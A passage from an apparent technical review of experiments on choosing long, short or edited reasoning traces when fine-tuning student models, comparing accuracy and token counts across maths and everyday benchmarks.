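so 1 means that the two models were level. The longest 1,000 of the 52,000 examples in a dataset called Alpaca scored 1.45 against the full dataset and 1.46 against a random 1,000. The rule was weaker on WizardLM, a dataset of 70,000 examples, where the longest 1,000 lost to the full dataset and the longest 4,200 scored 1.19. Models trained on the shortest answers did terribly, scoring between 0.15 and 0.21 against the full datasets.

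GPT-4 may simply favour long answers. To check this, Shen read 50 of the comparisons that the Alpaca model had won against the model trained on the full dataset. In 33, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. Shen agreed that the detail made these answers more helpful, and found only four cases in which GPT-4 had chosen a worse answer because of its detail. When Shen told GPT-4 to ignore length, its verdicts stayed the same 94% of the time. This check is weak, since GPT-4 may favour detail regardless of the prompt.

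Results on benchmarks that don't call for long answers are better evidence that the gain was partly real. The model trained on the longest 1,000 Alpaca examples averaged 49.9 on seven such benchmarks, compared with 47.9 for the model trained on a random 1,000 and 46.2 for the model trained on the full dataset.

The 33 comparisons matter more for verbosity than the scores do. They suggest that a chat model trained on long answers gives more detailed answers even when a plainer one would have been enough. But Shen selected long final answers, so this doesn't show that long traces have the same effect. Selecting by length also changed the mix of tasks. About 70% of the longest Alpaca examples asked the model to write, generate, create or compose something, and such requests naturally get longer answers than factual questions do.

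### Longest, middle and shortest traces

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the rule on reasoning traces in *SELECT2REASON*. They sorted 196,000 correct R1 traces from a public maths dataset by length, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the longest, middle or shortest 2%, 5% and 10% (roughly 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 examples).

On three sets of competition problems, the longest traces gave the best results at every size, and the middle-length ones came second. The shortest traces barely improved the starting model on AIME 2024 and made it worse on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, an easier competition.

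The shortest traces, however, are a poor test of brevity. One answers a request to add 6 and 4 and then add 30. Another belongs to a real maximisation problem but has nothing between its think tags. A student trained on such examples sees either trivial problems or no reasoning, so its poor scores aren't evidence that a concise solution to a hard problem is bad training data. The middle group is a fairer comparison, but its questions were probably also easier than those in the longest group.

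Yang and colleagues also selected by difficulty. They first tested which questions the starting model could solve with a short solution, and used the results to train a judge model to label questions as easy or difficult. The difficulty score was the judge's probability for "difficult", as a share of its total probability for the two labels. They then combined the two rankings:

$$\text{rank} = w \cdot \text{rank}_{\text{difficulty}} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{rank}_{\text{length}}$$

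The best of the five weights tested was $w = 0.25$, which relies mostly on length. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.0% | 10.6% | 55.8% |
| Random 10% | 33.1% | 26.7% | 75.3% |
| Longest 10% | 42.5% | 31.2% | 80.5% |
| Most difficult 10% | 41.0% | 31.2% | 78.7% |
| Combined ranking, 10% | 43.3% | 33.5% | 80.8% |
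| All 196,000 | 46.5% | 35.2% | 81.6% |

Selecting by length clearly beat random selection, but selecting by difficulty, without looking at the traces, did almost as well. The two methods differed by 1.5 points on AIME 2024, which is less than half of one of the competition's 30 problems. So most of the benefit of long traces could come from their questions. The experiment can't settle this, because hard questions also get longer traces, and the "most difficult" set must have contained many long ones.

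On a Chinese dataset of 110,000 R1 responses, however, selecting the most difficult 10% led to a higher score on AIME 2025 than selecting the longest 10% (19.4% versus 17.3%). The combined ranking again did best, with 20.6%.

### How much of the benefit comes from difficulty

Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, used a much wider range of questions, including engineering, medicine, law and philosophy. R1 answered the questions, and the main students were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To favour long responses without excluding short ones completely, the team kept a response of $l$ tokens with probability

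$$p = \left(\frac{l}{5000}\right)^{2.5}$$

A 1,000-token response therefore had a 1.8% chance of staying in the dataset, a 2,500-token response had an 18% chance, and any response of 5,000 tokens or more was certain to stay.

The team compared this "long" set with a random one and two others. One contained questions on which R1 disagreed with Llama-3.3-70B, a model that doesn't write long traces. The other favoured traces with varied reasoning strategies, such as checking and backtracking. The table shows each student's average score on four benchmarks: MATH-500 and three sets of questions on science and other subjects.

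| Selection | Llama, 10,000 examples | Llama, 100,000 | Llama, 500,000 | Qwen, 10,000 | Qwen, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.4 | 50.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 54.7 |
| Long | 47.5 | 51.4 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 55.3 |
| Models disagree | 47.6 | 51.9 | 51.6 | 53.3 | 55.3 |
| Varied strategies | 47.3 | 51.2 | 54.8 | 53.6 | 54.9 |

The long set beat the random one every time, but only by about half a point to a point. The other two methods did about as well, except that selecting by disagreement did poorly at 500,000 examples. Ten times as much random data helped the Llama student far more than any selection method did.

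Li and colleagues call length a "tough-to-beat baseline" but not the only cause of better performance. Their best evidence is that students trained on the set with varied strategies scored higher in every column than those trained on the random set, even though the two sets had almost the same distribution of lengths. The other successful sets differed from one another in their length distributions, so no single length was ideal.

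The team also had a Llama model rate each trace from 0 to 10 for unproductive rambling. With 10,000 training examples, the Llama student averaged 44.4 on the least verbose traces, 45.9 on the most verbose, and 46.4 on those rated 5, which matched random selection. Training on the most verbose traces therefore didn't work better than training on moderately verbose ones. The low score for the least verbose traces may be due more to easy questions than to low verbosity. The test also isn't very sensitive, because most traces had similar ratings.

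Careful selection may matter less than these comparisons between methods suggest. The s1 project chose its 1,000 questions for quality, difficulty and diversity, and Yang and colleagues note that it also tested the longest examples under the same budget. Li and colleagues' Llama student averaged 44.9 when trained on s1's examples and 44.7 when trained on a random 1,000 from their own data. Evidently, 1,000 examples from a good pool can do about as well without s1's selection. This doesn't show that the selection was useless, because the two pools contain different questions.

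### Length as a property of the question

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the usual length of a question's traces from the length of one trace. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. They generally trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and averaged its accuracy over eight maths, coding and science benchmarks.

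An ordinary chat model answered each candidate question directly, and the questions with the longest answers were kept. R1 then wrote the training traces for those questions. The selection didn't use R1's traces, so it couldn't favour traces that were long because R1's reasoning had gone off track. This was the best question filter tested for maths and science, and it raised the maths dataset's average score by about 4% over random selection. For coding, filtering by a model's rating of each question's difficulty worked better.

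This is good evidence that length is useful because it identifies demanding questions. But a question that needs a long answer from a chat model probably also needs a long trace from R1, so the students still trained on longer text.

Selecting by length among several answers to the same question gave no such benefit. For maths, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied different filters and trained on 31,600 of the remaining answers. Keeping the shortest answers gave an average score of 63.7% on the maths benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for a random selection, with standard errors of about a point each. For science, keeping the eight longest answers was the best filter, but training on every answer did about as well. The team ended up using no answer filter.

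The maths experiment tested two other filters. Having a GPT model verify the answers gave a score of 61.4%, lower than leaving them unchecked. Removing answers with long paragraphs, a readability rule that DeepSeek also applied to R1's data, hardly changed the maths score but cut the average on coding benchmarks from 14.9% to 5.7%.

### Why the longest traces can be both useful and wrong

Hassid and colleagues found that the shortest of several responses to a maths question is right much more often than the longest. This may seem to conflict with the results above, because one might expect responses that are wrong so often to make poor training data.

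The two findings concern different comparisons. Across questions, length is a sign of difficulty, while among traces for one question it is often a sign of trouble. The variance of trace lengths in a pool splits in the same way:

$$\text{Var}(l) = \text{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[l \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}(l \mid x)\big]$$

The first term comes from differences between questions $x$, and the second from differences between traces for the same question. Keeping the longest traces in the whole pool selects on both.

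Suppose one question normally takes 12,000 tokens to answer and another takes 4,000, but the only trace for the second includes two false starts and also reaches 12,000. Selecting by length treats the two traces as equally valuable, even though the first shows the student model how to solve a hard problem and the second trains it to use three times as many tokens as an easier one needs.

A correctness filter removes some traces of the second kind, and Yang and colleagues discarded incorrect traces before sorting the rest. Without that step, the longest traces would probably have included many more failed attempts, and selecting them might have looked worse.

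A curator could also choose hard questions and keep a short correct trace for each. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tried this. The shortest-answer result from Guha and colleagues suggests that it would reduce accuracy only slightly, at least in maths.

### More tokens as well as longer traces

A set of long traces also contains more text than the same number of short ones. Yang and colleagues made three passes through every subset, so the student given the longest traces trained on many more tokens than the student given the shortest.

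In the experiments by Li and colleagues, longer traces also meant more updates to the student model. Each batch contained about 400,000 tokens, and the student trained on each set of 10,000 examples six times. If a set's traces averaged 4,000 tokens, the student would get about 600 updates. With an average of 8,000, it would get about 1,200.

The extra tokens in long traces could account for much of their advantage. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 random examples raised the Llama student's average by 3.9 points. If each doubling adds the same amount, twice as many random examples would add about 1.2 points, slightly more than the 1.1 points the student gained from long traces. So if the long set contained twice as many tokens as the random one, a developer could have done equally well by training on the same number of tokens from random examples. The true ratio may be smaller, in which case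 some advantage would remain.

The table from Yang and colleagues makes a real effect of selection more plausible. Students trained on the longest 10% of traces beat those trained on a random 10% by 9.4 points on AIME 2024, a large gap to attribute to extra training tokens alone. A direct test would give every student the same number of tokens, but neither team reports one.

### Predicting quality without using length

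*From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose examples before the teacher has finished writing them. Reasoning models usually begin a trace by restating the problem, and the paper reports that the student's loss on the first 100 tokens can indicate how hard the problem is.

The loss of the unmodified student is a poor guide. So the team shifts the student's weights step by step in a random direction until the curve of its average loss changes from bending upwards to bending downwards, and measures the loss there:

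$$d_j = \mathcal{L}_j^{100}(\theta_0 + \epsilon\,\hat u)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original student, $\hat u$ is the direction, $\epsilon$ is the size of the shift and $j$ is the example. The team splits the questions from each source into two groups by this score and drops the easier group. It then measures the loss on the first 1,000 tokens for several other shifted versions of the student, clusters examples that behave alike, and samples evenly from the clusters for variety. Only the chosen examples get full traces.

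In maths, a model trained on 5,000 examples selected for their long traces matched one trained on 89,000 examples from an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, and a model trained on 7,500 beat it by 2.5%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the selection method because the teachers also differed. Jin and colleagues used QwQ-32B, while the older dataset came from R1, and Guha and colleagues had found QwQ-32B the better teacher for maths, by 71.6% to 64.8%.

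Jin and colleagues mention that a model's rating of difficulty works better than trace length for choosing examples. Yang and colleagues' results only partly support this, since length did slightly better on their main dataset. The difficulty-based method doesn't select for length, but it still drops easy questions and samples more from harder sources, so its traces are probably long.

### How much the students write

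Yang and colleagues measured output length, but only on AIME 2025. Higher-scoring students generally produced shorter responses. The best, DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student, used fewer than 10,000 tokens per response. The student trained on the combined selection also used fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively" than students trained on the other selections. The researchers conclude that training on long traces can lead to shorter responses.

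That's plausible on hard problems. Students trained on small random samples tended to repeat themselves, and a student that learns to reach an answer stops before the 16,384-token limit. But the result is weak evidence about easy questions, which a conventional model can answer in a few hundred tokens.

Li and colleagues measured length in more detail. They trained students on a mix of full R1 responses and condensed ones containing only R1's final answer. Each training question came with an instruction either to think carefully or to answer directly without thinking. They then tested the students on GPQA with the instruction to answer directly, with the instruction to think carefully, and with a think tag already in place so that the student had to write a trace. The table gives average tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

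| Training data | Answer directly | Think carefully | Forced trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full responses only | 5,134 (36.3%) | 7,817 (37.3%) | 8,741 (37.6%) |
| Condensed only | 321 (34.0%) | 541 (32.4%) | not tested |
| Random mix, 20% full | 511 (31.2%) | 1,056 (31.8%) | 8,642 (34.7%) |
| Random mix, 40% full | 847 (31.8%) | 1,643 (33.2%) | 9,155 (36.7%) |
| Random mix, 60% full | 730 (34.1%) | 1,683 (35.3%) | 7,140 (37.5%) |
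| Full for hard questions only | 799 (34.5%) | 2,033 (35.1%) | 7,562 (38.9%) |

The student trained only on full responses wrote over 5,000 tokens even when told to answer directly. Its training data never paired that instruction with a short answer, and adding condensed answers largely fixed the problem. Giving full traces only for questions on which R1 and Llama disagreed, which made up 36% of the data, worked best. When forced to write a trace, the student trained this way was more accurate than the one trained only on full responses.

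Even when told to answer directly, students trained on mixed data still wrote 1.6 to 2.6 times as much as the student trained on condensed answers, with little or no gain in accuracy. The increase may come from a small share of very long responses, which users would experience as occasional very slow replies. In the 40% mix, for example, the average would rise from 321 to 847 tokens if 6% of responses lapsed into a full-length trace and the rest stayed the same length.

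When Li and colleagues halved the maximum length of training examples to 8,192 tokens, the student trained on full responses averaged 440 tokens when told to think carefully, down from 7,817, and its accuracy fell to 32.5%. Halving the limit can't have shortened the average training example nearly that much. Perhaps the student no longer started a reasoning trace unless forced to.

These measurements all use difficult exam questions. To learn whether choosing long traces makes a student model wordy in everyday use, researchers would have to count the tokens it produces on simple questions and ordinary requests, and compare the counts with those of a student trained on a random selection of traces.

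The Chinese dataset shows why the answer isn't obvious. R1 wrote a longer trace for its question about the colour of mung bean porridge than for a word problem about saving up for a video game. R1's final answer gives the colour and then lists several factors that can change it, including additives. The combined ranking from Yang and colleagues puts general-knowledge questions like this one at the bottom, well below a competition problem with a trace more than ten times as long. Dropping the porridge question removes an everyday prompt with a relatively short trace, but also an example of overthinking one.

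## Experiments that select or edit for short traces

Several groups have trained models on short traces. Some choose the shortest of several correct traces, and others cut steps from a long one. One group trains a model to answer after seeing only the beginning of its trace.

### Picking the shortest of eight traces

The shortest-correct rule keeps the shortest trace that passes the verifier. Suppose the question is how many ways four people can sit round a circular table, if turning the whole table doesn't count as a new arrangement. The answer is 6, because one person can stay put while the other three take any of 3 × 2 × 1 orders. A model might write these eight invented traces:

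| What the trace does | Tokens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that there are four people and computes "4 choose 2" | 40 | 6 |
| Counts all 24 orders and forgets about turning the table | 90 | 24 |
| Fixes one person and arranges the other three | 130 | 6 |
| Counts 24 orders and divides by 4 | 190 | 6 |
| Fixes one person, then lists all six arrangements as a check | 420 | 6 |
| Answers 24, notices the mistake, divides by 4 and tests the method on three people | 610 | 6 |
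| Reaches 6, then decides that mirror images are the same | 880 | 3 |
| Reaches 6, doubts it and tries three more methods | 1,900 | 6 |

Six traces pass the verifier, averaging about 550 tokens, and the rule keeps the 40-token one. That trace is a lucky guess. "4 choose 2" counts the pairs in a group of four, which has nothing to do with seating, and for five people the same method gives 10 instead of 24. Without the guess, the rule would have kept the 130-token trace, which is short and sound.

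Drawing more traces makes this problem worse. If a share $g$ of draws are lucky guesses, and guesses are always shorter than sound solutions, then the chance that the rule keeps a guess after $n$ draws is

$$P(\text{guess kept}) = 1 - (1-g)^n$$

With $g$ at 5%, the chance is 34% for eight draws and 56% for sixteen. A developer who kept a random correct trace would pick a guess only about 5% of the time on a question the model nearly always gets right. The risk is especially high for multiple-choice questions, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

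### What the rule did to a reasoning model

*Correct, Concise and Complete* tests the rule on Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model. The team sampled eight responses to each of about 13,000 maths problems, many from competitions, and fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct ones.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
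| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 83.5% | 84.0% | 1,130 | 939 | −17% |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 39.7% | 39.5% | 2,980 | 2,915 | −2% |
| MATH-500 | 93.6% | 94.0% | 4,837 | 4,292 | −11% |
| GPQA | 55.5% | 55.8% | 7,284 | 6,459 | −11% |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.1% | 72.5% | 10,261 | 9,708 | −5% |
| AIME 2024 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 14,191 | 12,381 | −13% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.5% | 66.1% | 17,402 | 16,058 | −8% |
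| Average | 69.9% | 69.7% | 8,298 | 7,536 | −9% |

Accuracy barely changed, except on AIME 2025, the test with the longest responses. It fell there by less than one problem out of 30 and didn't fall on AIME 2024, so this is weak evidence that accuracy suffers on hard problems.

The 9% cut in length is also modest, given that the shortest of 20 responses to a competition problem in Hassid and colleagues' data was about half as long as a random one. Perhaps 13,000 examples can only slightly change the behavior of a model that has already had so much training.

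Some of the 9% may not come from choosing the shortest trace. The team didn't train a version on a random correct trace from each set of eight. Doing so would probably have shortened the output too, because wrong traces tend to be longer. The team also limited responses to 16,384 tokens during sampling, which is less than the model's average on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning with the same limit and no length penalty reduced the average to 7,633 tokens, almost as much as the shortest-correct rule did.

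### Small models that learn from their own short solutions

In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) drew sixteen solutions per question from each of five models and trained each model on its own shortest correct ones. The models have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and write ordinary worked solutions instead of long traces. On GSM8K's primary-school problems, average length fell from 242 tokens to 214 and accuracy from 78.1% to 77.1%. On the harder MATH problems, length fell from 480 tokens to 433 and accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.6%.

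When drawing several solutions and keeping the shortest, each doubling of the number of draws shortened the training data by about the same amount, so going from 128 draws to 256 gained only about as much as going from 8 to 16. Showing the model eight short human-written solutions before it answered was more effective. A single solution produced after seeing these examples was shorter, on average, than the shortest of 256 produced without them.

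The team's strongest version combined the two methods. For each question, they sampled 16 solutions after showing the model short examples by GPT-4o, added 16 ordinary solutions, and kept the shortest correct one of the 32. The ordinary solutions helped cover hard questions that the model got wrong when it imitated the short examples. Output fell to 153 tokens on GSM8K and 364 on MATH, with accuracies of 75.9% and 47.4%.

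The models used 20% to 40% fewer tokens on the two easiest of MATH's five levels, with smaller cuts on harder levels. Developers would want this pattern, which probably depends on choosing among solutions to the same question. Yang and colleagues took the shortest traces from a whole pool, which left them with sums like 6 + 4 + 30. Munkhbat and colleagues kept one solution for every question the model could solve, so the hard questions stayed in the data with solutions as long as they needed.

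However, these models reflected little to begin with. In a printed example about bolts of fibre, the original solution restates the question and announces each step, while the shorter one only does the arithmetic. A long trace also contains abandoned attempts and repeated checks, which are riskier to cut than announcements.

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes methods for making a short-reasoning model from a long-reasoning one. According to besthub.dev's *Inside Kimi 1.5*, a secondary summary, the developers drew eight samples and fine-tuned on the shortest correct one. They also used the shortest correct response as the preferred example in preference training.

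### Cutting steps out of a trace

Editing can start from a single trace, so it doesn't depend on the model happening to write a short one. Jiang, Li and Ferraro (2025), in *DRP*, had GPT-4o edit the traces of two of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

1. The student writes a trace for a maths problem.
2. GPT-4o splits the trace into steps that each use one skill, such as reading a given quantity or adding.
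3. It keeps each step, deletes it, rewrites it more briefly or merges it with its neighbours.
4. It joins the remaining steps into a fluent trace in the student's own tone, and adjusts the final answer if necessary.
5. The student then trains on the edited responses.

The training set had 8,000 examples from GSM8K and another set of maths problems. The table gives accuracy and average token count before and after training.

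| Test | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.7%, 1,443 | 83.4%, 721 | 91.7%, 917 | 94.1%, 328 |
| MATH-500 | 80.4%, 3,276 | 82.0%, 2,122 | 92.4%, 2,486 | 93.0%, 1,781 |
| AMC 2023 | 23/40, 6,516 | 27/40, 3,657 | 31/40, 4,845 | 33/40, 3,258 |
| AIME 2024 | 6/30, 10,484 | 10/30, 6,135 | 15/30, 8,674 | 15/30, 4,966 |

The cuts range from 28% to 64%, far more than the shortest-correct rule achieved with Qwen3-8B, and accuracy didn't fall on any test. The token counts use a cutoff of 12,000 because the students sometimes got stuck in loops. Without the cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter student averaged 54,339 tokens on AIME before the training. After the training, fewer of its responses ran close to the limit, so part of the benefit probably comes from the student stopping more reliably.

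The student's accuracy depends on how well the traces are edited. When GPT-4o edited whole traces without first splitting them into steps, the larger student's score on MATH-500 fell to 88.6%, and it solved 13 AIME problems instead of 15. When three other models did the editing, the student scored 0.6 to 2.2 points lower on MATH-500 than before the training.

Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, edited a teacher's traces before the student learned to write long ones. Their method, DLCoT, starts with correct traces from R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview. A language model divides each trace into a restatement of the problem, attempts at a solution, checks and a summary. The method then groups attempts that take the same approach and labels each attempt correct, incomplete or wrong. It deletes repeated attempts but keeps at least one per group, then lightly rewrites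 the text so the remaining parts connect.

When Qwen2.5-14B was trained on R1's traces, deleting all the repeated attempts from them cut its average AIME response from 28,527 tokens to 18,825. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 53.3%, a gain of two problems out of 30. That gain may well be noise, because deleting only one or two repeats per trace had lowered accuracy to 38.3%. On the easier MATH-500 and GSM8K benchmarks, responses shrank by 5% and 15% respectively, and accuracy fell by less than a point on each.

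Deleting the repeats helped Llama-3.1-8B most on easy problems. After training on R1's unedited traces, the model averaged 16,610 tokens on GSM8K, even though it got 93.0% of the problems right. Primary-school problems don't need that much text, so many of the responses must have run on without stopping. When the repeats were deleted from its training data, it averaged 3,796 tokens and scored 93.6%. On AIME it still wrote about 29,000 tokens and solved fewer than one problem in ten.

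### Answering from part of a trace

Silvestri and Cetin leave the traces as they are and change how much of each one the model sees. For every prompt $x$, a frozen copy of the model writes a full trace $r$ and an answer $y$. The method picks a random fraction between 0 and 1 and keeps that much of the beginning of the trace, $\bar r$. With a 1,000-token trace and a fraction of 0.3, the model in training sees the first 300 tokens. The loss then pushes its probabilities for the answer towards those of the frozen copy, which has seen everything:

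$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{frozen}}(y \mid x, r) \,\|\, p_\theta(y \mid x, \bar r)\big)$$

The method needs one trace per prompt and no verifier. If the frozen copy's answer is wrong, the model learns to reach the same wrong answer sooner.

Silvestri and Cetin tested Qwen3-4B by stopping its reasoning after 256 tokens and making it answer. Under this limit, training on the same kind of problem raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 86.3% on GSM8K and from 26.0% to 35.2% on MATH-500. The trained model also wrote shorter traces when allowed up to 8,192 tokens. The token counts in the next table combine the published averages for right and wrong answers, weighted by accuracy. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, and Dolci is a set of hard maths problems from Olmo 3's training data.

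| Test | Before | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5%, 880 | 93.6%, 270 | 93.6%, 270 |
| Countdown | 84.9%, 2,110 | 81.3%, 1,230 | 82.9%, 1,760 |
| MATH-500 | 91.4%, 3,060 | 91.2%, 1,890 | 86.2%, 1,480 |
| Dolci | 34.2%, 7,570 | 24.2%, 4,180 | 39.3%, 6,540 |

The shorter traces are surprising because the loss covers only the answer tokens. Perhaps a model that can answer earlier also tends to end its trace earlier. In one printed example, about sharing 25 lollipops, the original model redoes a subtraction before reaching the answer, then writes that it may have missed something and repeats the division. After training, the model works out the answer once and stops.

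Accuracy barely fell on easy problems, but results on hard ones were mixed. Training on Dolci lowered the model's accuracy on Dolci by 10 points, even though Silvestri and Cetin chose the checkpoint that scored highest on that test set. Training on GSM8K raised accuracy on Dolci by 5 points but lowered it on MATH-500 by 5. The gain on Dolci may come from more responses finishing within the 8,192-token limit, since the original model averaged 7,570 tokens on Dolci.

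A second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, went from 56.2% to 87.8% on MATH-500 after training on Countdown puzzles. Its correct traces there stayed about the same length, so shorter reasoning can't explain the improvement.

### Whether short traces lose the checking that hard problems need

The main objection to training on short traces is that the shortest correct trace is usually one in which the model was right the first time. A check would have been unnecessary there, but that is clear only afterwards. A model trained only on traces without checks may stop checking on problems where it makes mistakes.

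Suppose a model's first attempt is right with probability $p$, and checking corrects a share $c$ of its errors without changing any right answers. Its accuracy with checking is $p + (1-p)c$, so a student that stops checking loses $(1-p)c$. If checking corrects half of all errors, the loss is one point on an easy problem, where the first attempt is right 98% of the time, and 20 points on a hard one, where it is right 60% of the time. A benchmark of easy problems would barely show the loss.

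The best evidence for the objection comes from the DLCoT experiments. Luo, Song and colleagues deleted the repeated attempts from the data, then made a second version that also left out the wrong attempts. The accuracies below are for students trained on each version.

| Student and teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, R1's traces | 53.3% → 40.0% | 91.4% → 88.2% | 96.8% → 93.8% |
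| Qwen2.5-14B, QwQ's traces | 40.0% → 33.3% | 87.7% → 84.5% | 96.8% → 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, QwQ's traces | 23.3% → 15.0% | 69.7% → 62.8% | 95.9% → 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R1's traces | 8.3% → 6.7% | 62.8% → 65.5% | 93.6% → 94.8% |

Three of the four students got worse on every test, with the largest losses on AIME, while Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest student, mostly improved. The team thinks the three got worse because the teacher had later corrected many of the deleted mistakes, so the students no longer saw how to recover from an error. Deleting the mistakes also reduced the variety of approaches in the data. Gaps in the edited text could instead explain some of the losses.

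The scores in *Kimi k1.5* fit the objection too. Its long-reasoning model scored 77.5 on AIME and 96.2 on MATH-500, while its short-reasoning model scored 60.8 and 94.6. The gap is about ten times as large on AIME, the harder test. But other methods also shortened the short model's responses, including a length penalty and merging the weights of two models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the shortest-correct rule.

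Other losses seem to come from imitating another model's brevity. Jiang and colleagues trained a copy of the 7-billion-parameter student on short solutions that GPT-4o wrote from scratch. This copy lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 and solved two fewer AIME problems. GPT-4o's solutions averaged 186 tokens, compared with 330 for the edited traces, yet the student trained on them wrote more on all four tests than the student trained on the edited traces (6,417 tokens on AIME, for example, compared with 4,966). Perhaps GPT-4o's solutions skipped steps that the student needed, and it reverted to its earlier style on difficult problems.

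Munkhbat and colleagues found something similar on MATH. Their models averaged 40.4% accuracy with 400 tokens per answer after training on GPT-4o's solutions, and 47.4% with 364 tokens after training on the shortest of their own solutions. Brevity alone can't have caused the loss of accuracy, because the more accurate models also gave shorter answers.

Jiang and colleagues' edited traces are the strongest evidence against the objection. GPT-4o could delete backtracking, and neither student solved fewer AIME problems afterwards. This may not contradict the DLCoT result, because the students were at different stages. Those trained on the GPT-4o edits were DeepSeek's distilled models, which had already been trained on 800,000 samples from R1's pipeline. Light fine-tuning on 8,000 edited traces might not erase what they had learned about recovering from mistakes. The DLCoT students were learning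 to write long traces from the edited data itself. It therefore seems fairly safe to delete repeated solutions, but risky to delete every mistake from the traces first used to train a model to reason at length.

### Everyday questions and visible answers

Five papers give results before and after training on short or partial traces, but none reports a test of ordinary chat. *Correct, Concise and Complete* acknowledges that it measured only reasoning tasks. Munkhbat and colleagues trained their models for one maths dataset at a time and left broader use to future work.

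CommonsenseQA, which asks five-option multiple-choice questions about ordinary life, is the closest of the tests to everyday use. After training only on short maths traces, Qwen3-8B gave responses that were 17% shorter on CommonsenseQA, a larger reduction than on any of the maths tests. Brevity learned from maths can evidently spread to other subjects, which makes it more plausible that wordiness can too. The model still used 939 tokens, or about 700 words, per question.

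*Correct, Concise and Complete* also tests an edit to the text that the user sees. The model normally writes a summary of the solution between its trace and its final answer. The team removed these summaries from a set of training responses and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the edited responses. Average output fell from 8,298 tokens to 7,475 and accuracy was 70.1%, so the summaries weren't helping the model get answers right. Both token counts include the trace, so they don't show how much the visible text shrank. The team warns that the edit may make responses harder to follow. In chat, the text after the trace is the whole reply, so the same edit could remove the explanation the user asked for.

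## Tests of distilled models on trivial questions

Most of the experiments so far used exam questions, where a longer trace can improve the answer. A question such as "How many minutes equal 120 seconds?" needs almost no reasoning, and an ordinary chat model answers it in a few dozen tokens. If a model trained on R1's traces uses several hundred, the question's difficulty can't explain the extra length.

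### Repeated solutions

Chen and colleagues' best-known example is QwQ-32B-Preview's 901-token response to 2 plus 3. They also counted how many times a model solves the same problem within one response, using a language model to divide each response into solutions, meaning stretches of text that each state an answer. On elementary-school word problems, QwQ averaged 3.5 solutions and R1 averaged 4.5. Across their three maths test sets, when a model reached the right answer, its first solution was already right over 92% of the time.

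Both models repeated themselves more on easier problems. On the two easiest levels of MATH-500, R1 averaged 4.6 solutions, compared with 3.9 on the two hardest, even though its responses got longer as the problems got harder.

A second solution may be worth having if it uses a different method, so Chen and colleagues added a measure of variety. Let $T_i$ be the number of tokens in response $i$, and $D_i$ the number in solutions whose strategy hasn't appeared earlier in that response. The process efficiency over $N$ responses is

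$$\xi_P = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{D_i}{T_i}$$

QwQ's 13 solutions to 2 plus 3 use seven strategies. The first solutions using each strategy total 323 of the 901 tokens, an efficiency of 35.8%. On the elementary-school problems, R1 scored 64.3% on this measure and 45.9% on the earlier one, which counts only the tokens up to the first correct answer. The variety measure is lenient because it counts converting 2 and 3 to another number system as a separate strategy.

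The paper also prints a 936-token response to the same sum, from a model labelled DeepSeek-R1-Preview. The trace contains at least eleven solutions. The first reaches 5 with imagined apples, and later ones use fingers, a number line, the numbers in reverse order, and oranges and bananas. DeepSeek reports that R1 uses fewer than 100 tokens on "1 + 1 = ?", but "Preview" suggests a version from before R1's release, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

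### Distilled models and the chat models they came from

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, tested 28 reasoning models on much easier material. Their benchmark, S1-Bench, has 422 questions in English and Chinese. Some need a little reasoning, and some ask for common knowledge, such as the largest continent. Others give a simple instruction ("Output a four-digit number") or ask the model to classify a sentence. To make sure the questions were easy, the team kept only those that four small chat models each answered correctly in all 30 attempts.

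The table compares models trained on R1's traces with chat models of the same family and size. Token counts include both the trace and the final answer, and exclude responses that never ended. The s1.1 models were trained on R1's traces for the s1 project's 1,000 questions.

| Model | Starting model | Accuracy | Tokens | Tokens, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 100% | 646 | 80 |
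| R1 student, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 99.4% | 454 | 54 |
| R1 student, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 99.7% | 430 | 43 |
| R1 student, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 475 | 40 |
| R1 student, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.4% | 452 | 42 |
| s1.1, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 99.5% | 998 | 43 |
| s1.1, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 97.3% | 840 | 40 |
| s1.1, 7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 711 | 43 |

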